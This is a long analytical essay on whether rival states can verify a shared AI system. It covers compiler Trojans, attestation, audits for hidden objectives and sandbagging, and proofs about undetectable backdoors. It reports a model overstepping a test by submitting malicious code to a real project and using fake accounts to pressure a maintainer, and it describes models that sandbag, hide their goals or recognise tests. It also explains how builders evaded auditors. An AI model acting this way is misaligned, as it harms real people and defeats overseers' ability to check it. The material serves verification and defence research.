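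Even a simple processor that no one has tampered with runs whatever instructions it receives, and a compiler usually writes them. Partly for this reason, Britain and Norway made two versions of their device's software to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One was in Ada, a language that needs a compiler, and the other was in assembly code, which a much simpler program translates almost line by line. Assembly code is practical for a small detector, but not for the software that runs a large AI model.

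Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in a 1984 lecture. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. An engineer who read the compiler's source code would notice. But compilers are programs too, and people usually translate a new version of a compiler with the previous one. So the attacker makes a second change, which causes the compiler to add both changes whenever it translates a compiler. The attacker can then delete both changes from the source code. Anyone who translates that clean code with the altered compiler will still get another altered compiler.

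Reading source code therefore can't prove that a program is trustworthy, and the British reviewers of Huawei's code encountered a related problem. Programmers also can't just start again from trustworthy source code, because they would need a trustworthy compiler to build it.

David Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler. Suppose A supplies a compiler, both as source code and as a working program, and B has an unrelated compiler of its own. B takes three steps:

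1. B translates the source code of A's compiler with its own compiler. This produces a new compiler, which behaves as A's source code says it should. Its instructions differ from those in A's program, because a different compiler wrote them.
2. B uses this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. B compares the result with the program that A supplied, bit by bit.

If an untampered copy of A's compiler translated its own source code, it would produce the same result as step 2. If the files match, A's program contains only what its source code describes. If they don't, B has found either a Trojan or a harmless difference, such as a date stored in the file. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it exposed one that contained Thompson's trick.

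B's own compiler can have flaws, or even Trojans, as long as none of them affects this test in the same way. This suits rivals well, because each can use a compiler that the other had no part in making. But they should check where both compilers came from. Programmers have often built new compilers with old ones, so an old enough Trojan could have spread to both.

Wheeler's method also has limits. B still has to read A's source code, since a Trojan in the source itself will pass the comparison. The compiler has to give the same output every time from the same input. And if B runs the test on chips that A has rigged, A might be able to fake the match, so B should use its own computers, and A can repeat the test on different ones.

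### Confirming that the approved system is the one running

Once the parties have approved a model, its software and its hardware, they need to know that the approved version is the one running. They can check this with a procedure called remote attestation. An inspector sends the machine a fresh random number. A special part of the chip calculates a hash of the software the machine has loaded, then signs the hash and the random number with a secret key stored inside the chip. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. Because the random number is new each time, the machine can't replay an old answer.

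Harack and colleagues suggest repeating such exchanges every few seconds, which would leave little time for tampering. But AI chips often break down, so a chip's failure to respond doesn't prove cheating, and the inspector needs other evidence, from cameras or power meters, for example. Attestation also usually covers the software a machine loads when it starts, but an attacker may be able to alter the machine's memory later.

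The whole procedure depends on the secret key, because anyone who has copied it can run any software and still sign the approved hash. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, a post on a practitioner's blog, reports that researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors, including an Intel chip in March 2026. A hostile state with its own laboratory would probably do at least as well. Harack and colleagues assume that a great power with unrestricted physical access can defeat any safeguard in the hardware.

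They therefore propose that inspectors from both sides first examine the building, the machines and the cables, and confirm that nothing else inside could send or receive signals. The inspectors would then seal the equipment so that opening it would leave a mark, and watch the entrances. Only then could they learn much about the software from attestation. Some of this can be quite cheap. For instance, inspectors can put glitter glue on a chip and photograph the pattern, which is very hard to reproduce, so they can recognise the chip later.

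Neither party should control the building alone. With joint guards or a site in a neutral country, A would have to get past B's people to attack the key. But Harack and colleagues say that few institutions, if any, could withstand a long attack by the most capable states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly predicts that states could get around the hardware-based checks it describes until researchers make substantial progress.

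### Every update reopens the question

Changing a single character in the software changes its hash, so attestation will flag even a harmless correction until both sides approve it. The machine could accept only updates that both sides have signed, but a side that knew of a flaw in its favour could then refuse to sign the repair. If the two sides let either one update the machine alone in an emergency, that side could install a Trojan.

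The risk from updates also accumulates. If each update has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a Trojan that nobody notices, the chance that monthly updates introduce at least one within three years is about 52 per cent. The parties can lower this risk by making fewer and smaller updates, and by comparing each new version line by line with the previous one. But delaying repairs to combine them into one update leaves known flaws open for longer, and attackers who use AI may find and exploit them quickly.

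The machine must also block rollbacks to earlier versions. An old version has genuine signatures from both sides, so it would pass attestation unless the inspector also checked its date or version number. A party that couldn't get a new Trojan approved might try to reinstall an old version whose flaws it knew.

Hardware wears out, and each replacement chip could be rigged. The parties could make a large stock of spares at the beginning, dismantle a random sample, and keep the rest under both sides' seals. They would then not need to trust a new production run whenever a chip failed. The stock would eventually run out or become too slow for newer models, and the parties would have to agree on a new chip, perhaps when relations between them were worse.

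## Inspecting a model that the other side built

Rivals who can't spend years building a shared system together can let one side build it and the other inspect it. The inspector receives a finished network from someone who had ample opportunity to hide a Trojan in it. The two sides first have to agree on what the inspector may see. The inspector then tests how the model behaves, examines its internal activity, checks the training record and decides whether to accept the model. Most of these steps reveal some of the builder's secrets.

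### Agreeing on access

Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties in evaluating another country's AI model. The inspector has to know it is examining the right model, the procedure has to be secure for both sides, and the tests have to work. Remote attestation can identify the model if the hardware is trustworthy. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful about the tests because the science of evaluating models is still young.

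Black-box access is the least risky for the builder. The inspector learns what the model can do, and with enough answers it could train an imitation. White-box access is riskier, especially if the weights leave the builder's premises. The inspector could then retrain a copy for its own purposes, or search for inputs that fool the model. If it found any, it might keep them secret and use them after signing the agreement. Sharing the training record is usually the riskiest, because it shows the inspector how to make more such models.

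The inspector also has to keep its test questions secret, which it can't do if the model runs on the builder's computers. Both sides therefore have a reason to hold the inspection on machines that neither controls alone.

The best-known experiment on hidden goals suggests that inspectors' access to a model matters a great deal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give whatever answers it expected a reward model (a program that grades answers during training) to score highly, even when those answers were bad. They also trained it not to admit to this goal. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its goal or how the researchers had trained it.

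The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the goal. Between them, they tried unusual prompts, searched the training data and examined the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only ask the model questions and did not find the goal.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would fit any chance from about 19 to 99 per cent. The successful teams also had two advantages over the fourth, the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. This model pursued its goal in ordinary conversations, whereas a Trojan would wait for a trigger.

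### Testing how it behaves

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave inspectors the harder problem of identifying models that sandbag, or do worse on a test than they could. Most of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed poorly unless the input contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. A second team of about the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

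The passwords were hard to guess. For one model, Cedar, the password was a string of otherwise unused symbols at the start of the input. Another, Oak, did badly on hacking tasks when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces, and better when it was indented by two. The builders also gave some models harmless oddities to attract suspicion, such as using too many double negatives or switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

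The first phase took the inspectors 160 hours of work. They read the models' answers, tried many different prompts (including Bible verses) to see whether scores would jump, and measured some of the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught Oak, but accused all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to use.

Cedar escaped detection because its builders had trained it to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. They trained it partly to match the probabilities the weaker model gave to each possible next word, which worked better than copying its text alone. A builder therefore has a reason to withhold such probabilities from an inspector who might want to imitate its model.

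One of the honest models was a copy of the model the inspectors were using as a trusted reference, padded to look larger. The inspectors put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95 per cent, because they had expected a larger model to be more capable and read its ordinary failures as deliberate.

In an earlier trial game, the builders made only a token effort to fool the inspectors. With 40 hours of work, the inspectors caught one of two sandbagging models and made no false accusations. They did worse in the later game despite having four times as long, which suggests that the builders' effort mattered more than the inspectors'.

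Sandbagging is in one respect easier to notice than a Trojan, because a sandbagging model does badly on ordinary tests, while a Trojan that favours one state might leave every test score unchanged.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) included a bias closer to what rivals would fear, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. This was one of 14 hidden behaviours, and the researchers gave one to each of 56 models. They trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, and varied the training methods to see which made the behaviours hardest to find.

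The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write about 25,000 tokens, or roughly 19,000 words, before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. Using an ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

The most effective tools also required no access to the weights, only more control over the model's input text. For example, the auditor could make the model continue a piece of raw text or begin its answer with certain words. These methods made no difference when the auditor had to invent the inputs itself, but success rose to between 52 and 58 per cent when a second AI model supplied many varied inputs. The auditor had the same access in both cases, so the whole gain came from using it more skilfully.

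One of these tools exposed a behaviour that worked much like a Trojan. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when it had the model write the user's next message, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because training had left a trace of the trigger. The auditor followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

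A builder who refuses to hand over weights should therefore still be able to offer this kind of control, which reveals few secrets. But a skilled builder can train a model to resist it. On the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained most effectively to hide their behaviour, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave well during an inspection because it recognises the test. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, passing 300 tests is no stronger evidence than passing 30, and the failure rate that the inspector can rule out with 95 per cent confidence rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. The inspector can't correct for this without knowing which tests the model recognised.

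An incident at AISI in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to interpret a model's behaviour in a test. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off and the internet connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real harm.

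As far as anyone knows, nobody had planted this behaviour. To understand it, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

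The researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far and let it continue. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that when they edited this summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. The model also mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse.

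This makes both good and bad results harder for an inspector to interpret. If the model behaves badly, the builder can argue that it treated the test as a game and would never behave that way in a real situation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. That seems right for a shared system, since a model that wrongly concludes that a real person is simulated might make the same mistake about a real missile.

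Inspectors can also test the builder's other likely excuse, that a bad result was a freak accident, by repeatedly restarting the model from one point in the record of the incident. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model launched the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

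Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in the same kind of test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the evaluation. In April 2026, AISI had found that two Claude models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test. Two hostile states are unlikely to settle such a question when a cooperative developer and a government institute can't.

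Reading the model's written reasoning is only of limited help. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic has acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably not have flagged the attack, because the model's invalid reasoning made it look justified.

Inspectors can make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that the tested models couldn't reliably tell from real use. But small clues can still reveal the evaluator. When AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who its operator was.

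Models have picked up this ability without anyone meaning to give them an advantage over a rival. A dishonest builder could train it on purpose, using examples of the inspector's past tests. It could also make the Trojan activate only after an event that the inspector can't easily fake. In a system with access to satellite pictures, for example, the Trojan could stay inactive until the pictures showed that the other side had really dismantled its missiles.

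### Looking inside the model

With white-box access, an inspector can look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, regardless of its answers. One method is a probe, a simple formula trained to distinguish one kind of internal activity from another. Taylor and colleagues told a model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded its activity in each case, and trained probes on the recordings.

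The probes worked on Cedar, the sandbagging model that the inspectors' other methods missed in the first phase. Its deception scores were high across many tasks, and no other model's were so consistently high. But the inspectors weren't sure what the probes were measuring, so they gave this evidence little weight and recommended Cedar anyway. They had some reason to be cautious, because the double negatives that the builders had added to two models also set off the probes, and the inspectors found no clean way to correct for them.

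Another tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into many separate patterns, some of which match ideas that people recognise. In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' models, which was unfairly sceptical of AI regulation, the tool picked out patterns about regulation and criticism of government. With these patterns to guide its questions, the auditor found the bias in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one of 16 by chatting alone.

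Overall, though, the white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. The white-box tools raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by an average of about four points on those trained more thoroughly to hide their behaviour. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults.

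White-box access still has value, as both Casper and colleagues and the result of the four-team experiment indicate. The auditor was a small AI model that often failed to understand what the tools had found. In one case, a tool picked out patterns related to the format of programming puzzles, but the auditor never connected them to the hidden behaviour, which was cheating on programming tests. A more skilled inspector might get much more from the same access.

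White-box access also lets an inspector retrain the model. In their second phase, Taylor's inspectors retrained some of the models, each time on a single correct answer to a test question. An honest model should improve little from one example, whereas a model that has been hiding its ability may reveal it. Cedar's scores jumped, and the inspectors caught the model. The inspectors ran out of time to try this with Oak on hacking tasks, where later analysis showed it would have improved by 35 percentage points. Some honest models also improved, one by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

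Retraining worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, since one good example restored the full ability of both dishonest models. An inspector may not be able to remove a Trojan this way without finding it first, because the method depended on training the model on the task where it was misbehaving. Training it to stop refusing requests did nothing, and training on one task didn't reliably reveal sandbagging on another. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed more generally that standard safety training can fail to remove behaviour that researchers deliberately planted.

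A builder may accept probes more readily than retraining. The two sides could run an agreed probe on a sealed machine and release only its scores, but an inspector who can retrain the model freely can also repurpose it. The two sides could limit this risk by destroying each retrained copy after the test.

### Checking the training record

In build-and-inspect, the inspector gets the training record from the side it suspects. The inspector can recompute parts of the training, as partners in joint construction would, and then search the data and code for anything that might have planted a Trojan.

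The four-team experiment is encouraging because all three successful teams had the training data. But a complete record doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain the model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on other incidents in which its models had acted against real systems during tests. Mythos 5 had shown biased reasoning in one of them, and Anthropic searched its own training for the cause. It couldn't identify a single root cause, even though it knew how it had trained the model and didn't depend on a rival's cooperation. A deliberate Trojan might be easier to trace because somebody must have added it, but that person would also have tried to make the addition look innocent.

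Inspectors can also interview the people who built the model. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes would probably work well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates both as relatively simple to set up, but calls their effectiveness unclear. Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people took part in the violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on whether those people can lie undetected. This caution seems right for a Trojan, because a secret training run may need hundreds of staff, whereas Taylor's team of three or four people prepared models good enough to defeat the inspectors.

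The record is also the hardest thing to get from the builder. It includes methods that the builder may use in its other models, so the builder might refuse to hand it over even with nothing to hide. The inspector could ask to search the record on the builder's premises and take nothing away. The inspector would then have to trust that the builder had shown it everything, although redoing the computation on agreed hardware would expose many omissions.

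### What outside auditors can see today

In September 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that endorses more outside auditing. According to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, the accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". In December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

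The announced terms set no minimum level of access, so each company can presumably agree on the level with the auditor it hires. Such an auditor may do useful work, but its position differs greatly from that of a rival state's inspector because the company chooses and pays it.

Government testers also depend on the companies' goodwill. AISI, for example, gets its access through voluntary agreements. In the Mythos 5 investigation, its researchers could read the model's raw reasoning, which is more than ordinary black-box access provides. But they concluded they would need more information about the model's training to establish what had driven its actions.

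Anthropic gave an outside investigator more access after the incidents it reported in September. It arranged for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate for eight weeks. METR may read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. This access is generous by current standards and probably comes closest to what a rival would ask for. But Anthropic offered it after the incidents had happened, to an organisation that doesn't want to compete with it.

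### How far the detection rates carry over to a hostile state

These experiments provide the nearest available estimates of the detection rate, d.

| Inspectors | Access | Hidden behaviour found | Honest models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams (Marks and colleagues) | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams | Not measured |
| Human team (Marks and colleagues) | Questions and answers only | 0 of 1 team | Not measured |
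| Human team, simple models (Taylor and colleagues) | Questions and answers only | 1 of 2 models | 0 of 3 |
| Human team, harder models (Taylor and colleagues) | Internal activity, but no retraining | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Same team and models | Retraining as well | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |
| Small AI model (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Ordinary chat | 35.5% | Not measured |
| Same AI model | Best black-box tool | 58.0% | Not measured |
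| Same AI model, hardest targets | Average over all tools | 22.2% | Not measured |

Taylor and colleagues warn that their numbers are too small to estimate detection rates. The percentages from Sheshadri and colleagues are based on far more attempts, but the test conditions favoured the auditor, which knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and could make ten guesses. An inspector of a shared system wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

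A state could put far more effort into an inspection than these auditors did, with a more capable AI model, hundreds of engineers and months of work. Repeating the same audit would help less than one might expect, because the attempts weren't independent. If each attempt on the hardest models had an independent 22 per cent chance of success, 16 attempts would find the behaviour 98 per cent of the time. But the auditor found one behaviour by chatting in 60 of 64 attempts and another in only one of 16, so further attempts would mostly have repeated the same successes and failures.

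A hostile builder could also do far more to hide a behaviour than the researchers did. Taylor and colleagues barred their builders from training models to defeat tools that examine internal activity, although earlier research had shown that this is possible. A state would not follow that rule. Sheshadri and colleagues added each behaviour by briefly training a finished model further, and they acknowledge that this may leave traces that make the behaviour easier to find. A state could instead insert a Trojan gradually, throughout the model's training. It could also test its models against every published auditing tool and submit only one that had passed them all.

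A builder who can choose how to hide a Trojan will choose the way that works best, so the 22 per cent is more relevant than the 58. Even 22 per cent may be too high an estimate for a state that has prepared for years, because most of the 14 behaviours appeared whenever the right subject came up, and a real Trojan could have a trigger that nobody would guess. In some cases, there are also mathematical limits on what any inspector can find. An inspector might do better with the full training record, which neither Taylor's inspectors nor the AI auditor had, but nobody has yet measured how much it would help against a builder who was trying to deceive the inspector.

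### Deciding whether to accept

Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the builder planted a Trojan, and the inspection raises no false alarms. With Tomasik's payoffs, the inspector should accept the system only if a clean result brings that chance down to 1 in 6 or less. A detection rate of 58 per cent brings the chance down to about 15 per cent, which is just enough. A rate of 22 per cent leaves it at 25 per cent, so the inspector should refuse.

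But the builder also responds to the detection rate. If it expects a rate of 22 per cent, planting a Trojan is worth 89 to it when discovery leads back to the race and 78 when discovery leaves it with nothing, while honesty is worth only 60. Even the best overall rate, 58 per cent, is below the 80 per cent needed to deter a builder that would merely return to the race if caught.

False alarms can make an inspection worse than useless. In the second phase of Taylor's game, the inspectors passed half of the dishonest models and only a third of the honest ones. If those rates held in general, a clean result would raise the chance of a Trojan from 30 to 39 per cent, and the inspector would be better off ignoring it. The sample is far too small to support such precise figures, but this is a risk whenever a builder can make honest models look strange and dishonest ones look normal.

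The two sides should agree in advance on what counts as a failure. To win Taylor's game, the inspectors had to be at least 90 per cent confident about each dishonest model and no more than 50 per cent suspicious of each honest one, and they had to support every accusation with evidence that a referee could follow. Rivals would need a similar rule, because a side that rejects a system on suspicion alone will look as if it wants to escape the deal. But such a standard can be hard to meet. In the first phase, before the inspectors could retrain the models, the best evidence against Cedar came from probes that the inspectors themselves didn't trust, and a builder would have disputed it fiercely.

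The two sides also have to decide what happens after a failed inspection. The builder may say that the fault was accidental and offer a corrected model. If the inspector always agrees to look again, a dishonest builder can keep trying. If inspections detect a Trojan 58 per cent of the time, a builder who hides a new one in each model has a 42 per cent chance of getting one through on the first attempt and about an 80 per cent chance within three. The chance may be higher still, because every rejection teaches the builder something about the inspector's methods. The agreement should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the inspector should hold back some tests for resubmitted models.

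## When a hidden Trojan escapes the inspector

The inspectors in these experiments were few and had little time, so a state might expect to do much better by spending more. Whether spending more could ever be enough is partly a mathematical question, and theorists have answered it for some kinds of model.

### Detection as a game

In the simplest version of the game, the builder tosses a fair coin to decide whether to train a model honestly or plant a Trojan in it. The inspector then examines the model and guesses which it is. Guessing without examining the model would be right half the time. An inspector that detects 60 per cent of Trojans but also flags 50 per cent of honest models is right only 55 per cent of the time. The inspector is right with probability ½ + (d − α)/2, where d is the detection rate and α is the false alarm rate. A Trojan is undetectable if no inspector can get d noticeably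 above α.

Whether an inspector can find a hidden Trojan depends largely on how much computing it can do. With unlimited computing, it could run the model on every possible input and check every answer. But an inspector that tried 10¹⁸ ten-word phrases a second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years to try all 10⁴⁷. Theorists therefore ask what an efficient inspector can do, meaning one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

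In another version, the inspector watches inputs as they arrive and tries to recognise the trigger, instead of judging the model in advance. This should be easier because the builder has to reveal the trigger to use it, but it only helps if the inspector can stop the system before it acts.

### Trojans that no efficient inspector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder can plant some Trojans that no efficient inspector can find. The result covers any model that sorts inputs into categories if the inspector has only black-box access. If the inspector has white-box access, the result covers only certain simple networks, but it holds even if the inspector also has the training data.

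Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) went further in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They showed that, for one class of deep networks, even an inspector with unlimited computing power can barely tell a tampered model from an honest one. Such an inspector could test every input and find weak spots, pairs of different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. But honest models in this class have them too. The tampering lets the builder know where one is, while nobody else can find any in a reasonable time.

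### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

These proofs assume that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. The most basic assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022), nobody has proved that any calculation is one-way. The black-box result requires secure digital signatures, which exist if one-way functions do. The white-box results require more specific assumptions, one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and another about the difficulty of finding a pattern hidden in random data.

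In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports. The hypothesis said that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time in the worst case. But the new algorithm is still not efficient in the theorists' sense, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out, and the 2022 results need only that their problems have no efficient solution. For example, a method that takes 2^√n steps on a problem of size n would be fast enough to refute the hypothesis, yet it would need about 10³⁰ steps when n is 10,000.

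The lattice assumption was challenged more directly in November, when Anthropic published an attack on some lattice problems. The attack needs a quantum computer with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). It also works only on lattices with extra structure, whereas the 2022 result relies on lattices in general. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes Anthropic as saying that its other findings raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

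Other discoveries remain secret. In December the National Security Agency warned that AI companies had told it of findings that affect some cryptography now in use. But Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that American agencies see no immediate and widespread threat. After the warning, Google and Mozilla began to abandon P-256, a widely used standard for digital signatures, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.

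So the assumptions still stand, though somewhat less certainly than before. Breaking one signature scheme wouldn't help inspectors find new Trojans, because a builder could use another scheme. But it could expose a Trojan already planted, so a builder can't be sure that a Trojan will stay hidden from a rival that keeps the model and waits. If one-way functions don't exist, the inspector would gain, but the parties would lose the hashes, sealed numbers and signed attestations that the rest of their agreement depends on.

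### Which models an inspector can defend

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the version of the game in which the inspector sees the input:

1. The builder chooses an honest model and the mix of inputs that it will meet.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that mix.
3. The builder makes a rigged model, which must answer differently on the trigger but may differ from the honest model on at most a small share ε of inputs.
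4. The inspector receives either the honest model with an ordinary input or the rigged model with the trigger, with equal probability, and says which.

Suppose each electronic lock opens to exactly one of a million codes. The honest lock opens to code A, and the randomly chosen trigger is code B. The only lock that responds differently to B is the one that opens to B instead of A, so the builder has to use it. The inspector can raise the alarm whenever the code it receives opens the lock, because a random code has only a one-in-a-million chance of opening an honest lock.

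The builder must choose the honest lock before it learns the trigger. If it could choose after learning that the trigger was B, it would choose a lock that opens to B and rig it to open to C instead. The inspector would then almost always see a code that fails to open the lock, whether or not the builder had cheated, and could only guess whether it had.

For an inspector with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The locks have a VC dimension of 1, since a lock can accept or refuse any single code but can't accept two. Christiano and colleagues proved that the inspector can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If a class can produce every pattern on 1,000 inputs, an inspector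 who knows the answers to 999 of them can't infer the last, so a builder can change that one unnoticed.

The inspector's winning strategy is to collect the suspect model's answers on a random sample of inputs, train a fresh model on them, and run that model on the input in question. The inspector repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the suspect model's, the inspector raises the alarm. Each sample must be small enough that it rarely includes a rigged answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and rigged answers on one input in ten million, samples of about two million would keep the error rate to roughly 0.15 per cent.

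The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. An efficient version exists for any class that is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast method can closely imitate any model in the class given enough of its answers. Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through yes-or-no questions. If the inputs are random strings of 0s and 1s and the tree has 1,000 end points, the chance that an input needs 30 or more questions is less than one in a million. A builder who wants to change the answer on very few inputs needs many questions to single them out, so the trigger ends up deep in the rigged tree, and the inspector can detect it just by counting the questions an input needs.

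No such shortcut works for computer programs in general. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient inspector can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions exist and that software can scramble a program's code enough to hide how it works. Large neural networks can imitate such programs, so no efficient defence can protect every network. Networks produced by ordinary training may well be easier to defend, and the researchers think such training is unlikely to produce the kind of scrambling used in their proof. They also point out that the inspector in the proof could easily recognise the trigger if it had a secret the builder used during construction. This is a good argument for demanding the training record, although a dishonest builder would try to leave the secret out.

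Assuming a random trigger favours the inspector when the builder is a rival state. The assumption suits a Trojan that has to work on whatever message the builder later needs to send, but a state could choose a convenient trigger years in advance. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a builder with this freedom could easily make the Trojan undetectable. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game in which the attacker can choose particular inputs but not the overall mix. It finds that a defence exists for every task with a limited VC dimension, so the inspector's chances depend a good deal on which of these choices the builder controls.

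### Removing a Trojan without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how an inspector might remove a Trojan that it can't detect. They compare this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers. Suppose it keeps only the last four digits of each result, and somebody has made it give wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of all possible sums. To find 2,718 + 3,141, a user picks a random number, say 1,204, and has the program work out 2,718 + 1,204 = 3,922, then 3,141 − 1,204 = 1,937, and finally 3,922 + 1,937 = 5,859. Even if the original sum is one of the corrupted ones, the program almost certainly never has to do it. All three steps will be right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer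 raises the chance of being right to about 99 per cent.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended the idea to models whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer is a straight-line function of a sensor reading, and the inspector needs the answer for a reading of 9. The inspector can instead run the model on two random readings, such as 2 and 5. If the answers are 7 and 13, the line through them gives 21 at 9, and a Trojan triggered only by 9 has no effect. The inspector repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The method needs only black-box access, and for some patterns, such as shallow decision trees, a related method can produce an entire clean model.

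The inspector doesn't have to assume the builder is honest, but it does have to check that the model is accurate on average, which random tests can do, and know that the true answers are close to the assumed pattern. A judgement about whether a new radar station breaches a treaty almost certainly doesn't follow a straight line or a simple formula in the pixels of a satellite picture. The method might still protect simpler parts of a shared system, such as the conversion of sensor readings into quantities, if the parties keep those parts separate. The method also adds error, which in the basic version for straight-line patterns can grow in proportion to the number of input variables.

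Cruder kinds of washing are less reliable. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to each input to try to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the inspector knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and a builder who knows how much noise to expect can design around it. They also showed that some Trojans survive further training. *ServeGuard* (2026) also defends against hidden behaviour instead of detecting it, by certifying that a model confines certain hidden channels.

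### How much a clean report should change

A clean result multiplies the odds of a Trojan by (1 − d)/(1 − α), where d is the detection rate and α is the false alarm rate. If the Trojan is undetectable, d equals α and the odds don't change. An inspector who began with a 30 per cent suspicion should still have it after months of work and a clean result. Even if the inspector does slightly better, with a detection rate of 22 per cent and a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, suspicion falls only to 29.5 per cent, still far above the one in six that would justify accepting the system.

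The inspector usually won't know whether the builder can make an undetectable Trojan. If half of all builders who cheat can, an inspector who finds every ordinary Trojan will still catch only 50 per cent of cheats. For an inspector who initially saw a 30 per cent chance of cheating, that rate is slightly too low to justify accepting a system that passes, and searching better for ordinary Trojans can't raise it. The inspector can reduce the risk only by learning more about what the builder can do or by limiting how the builder may work.

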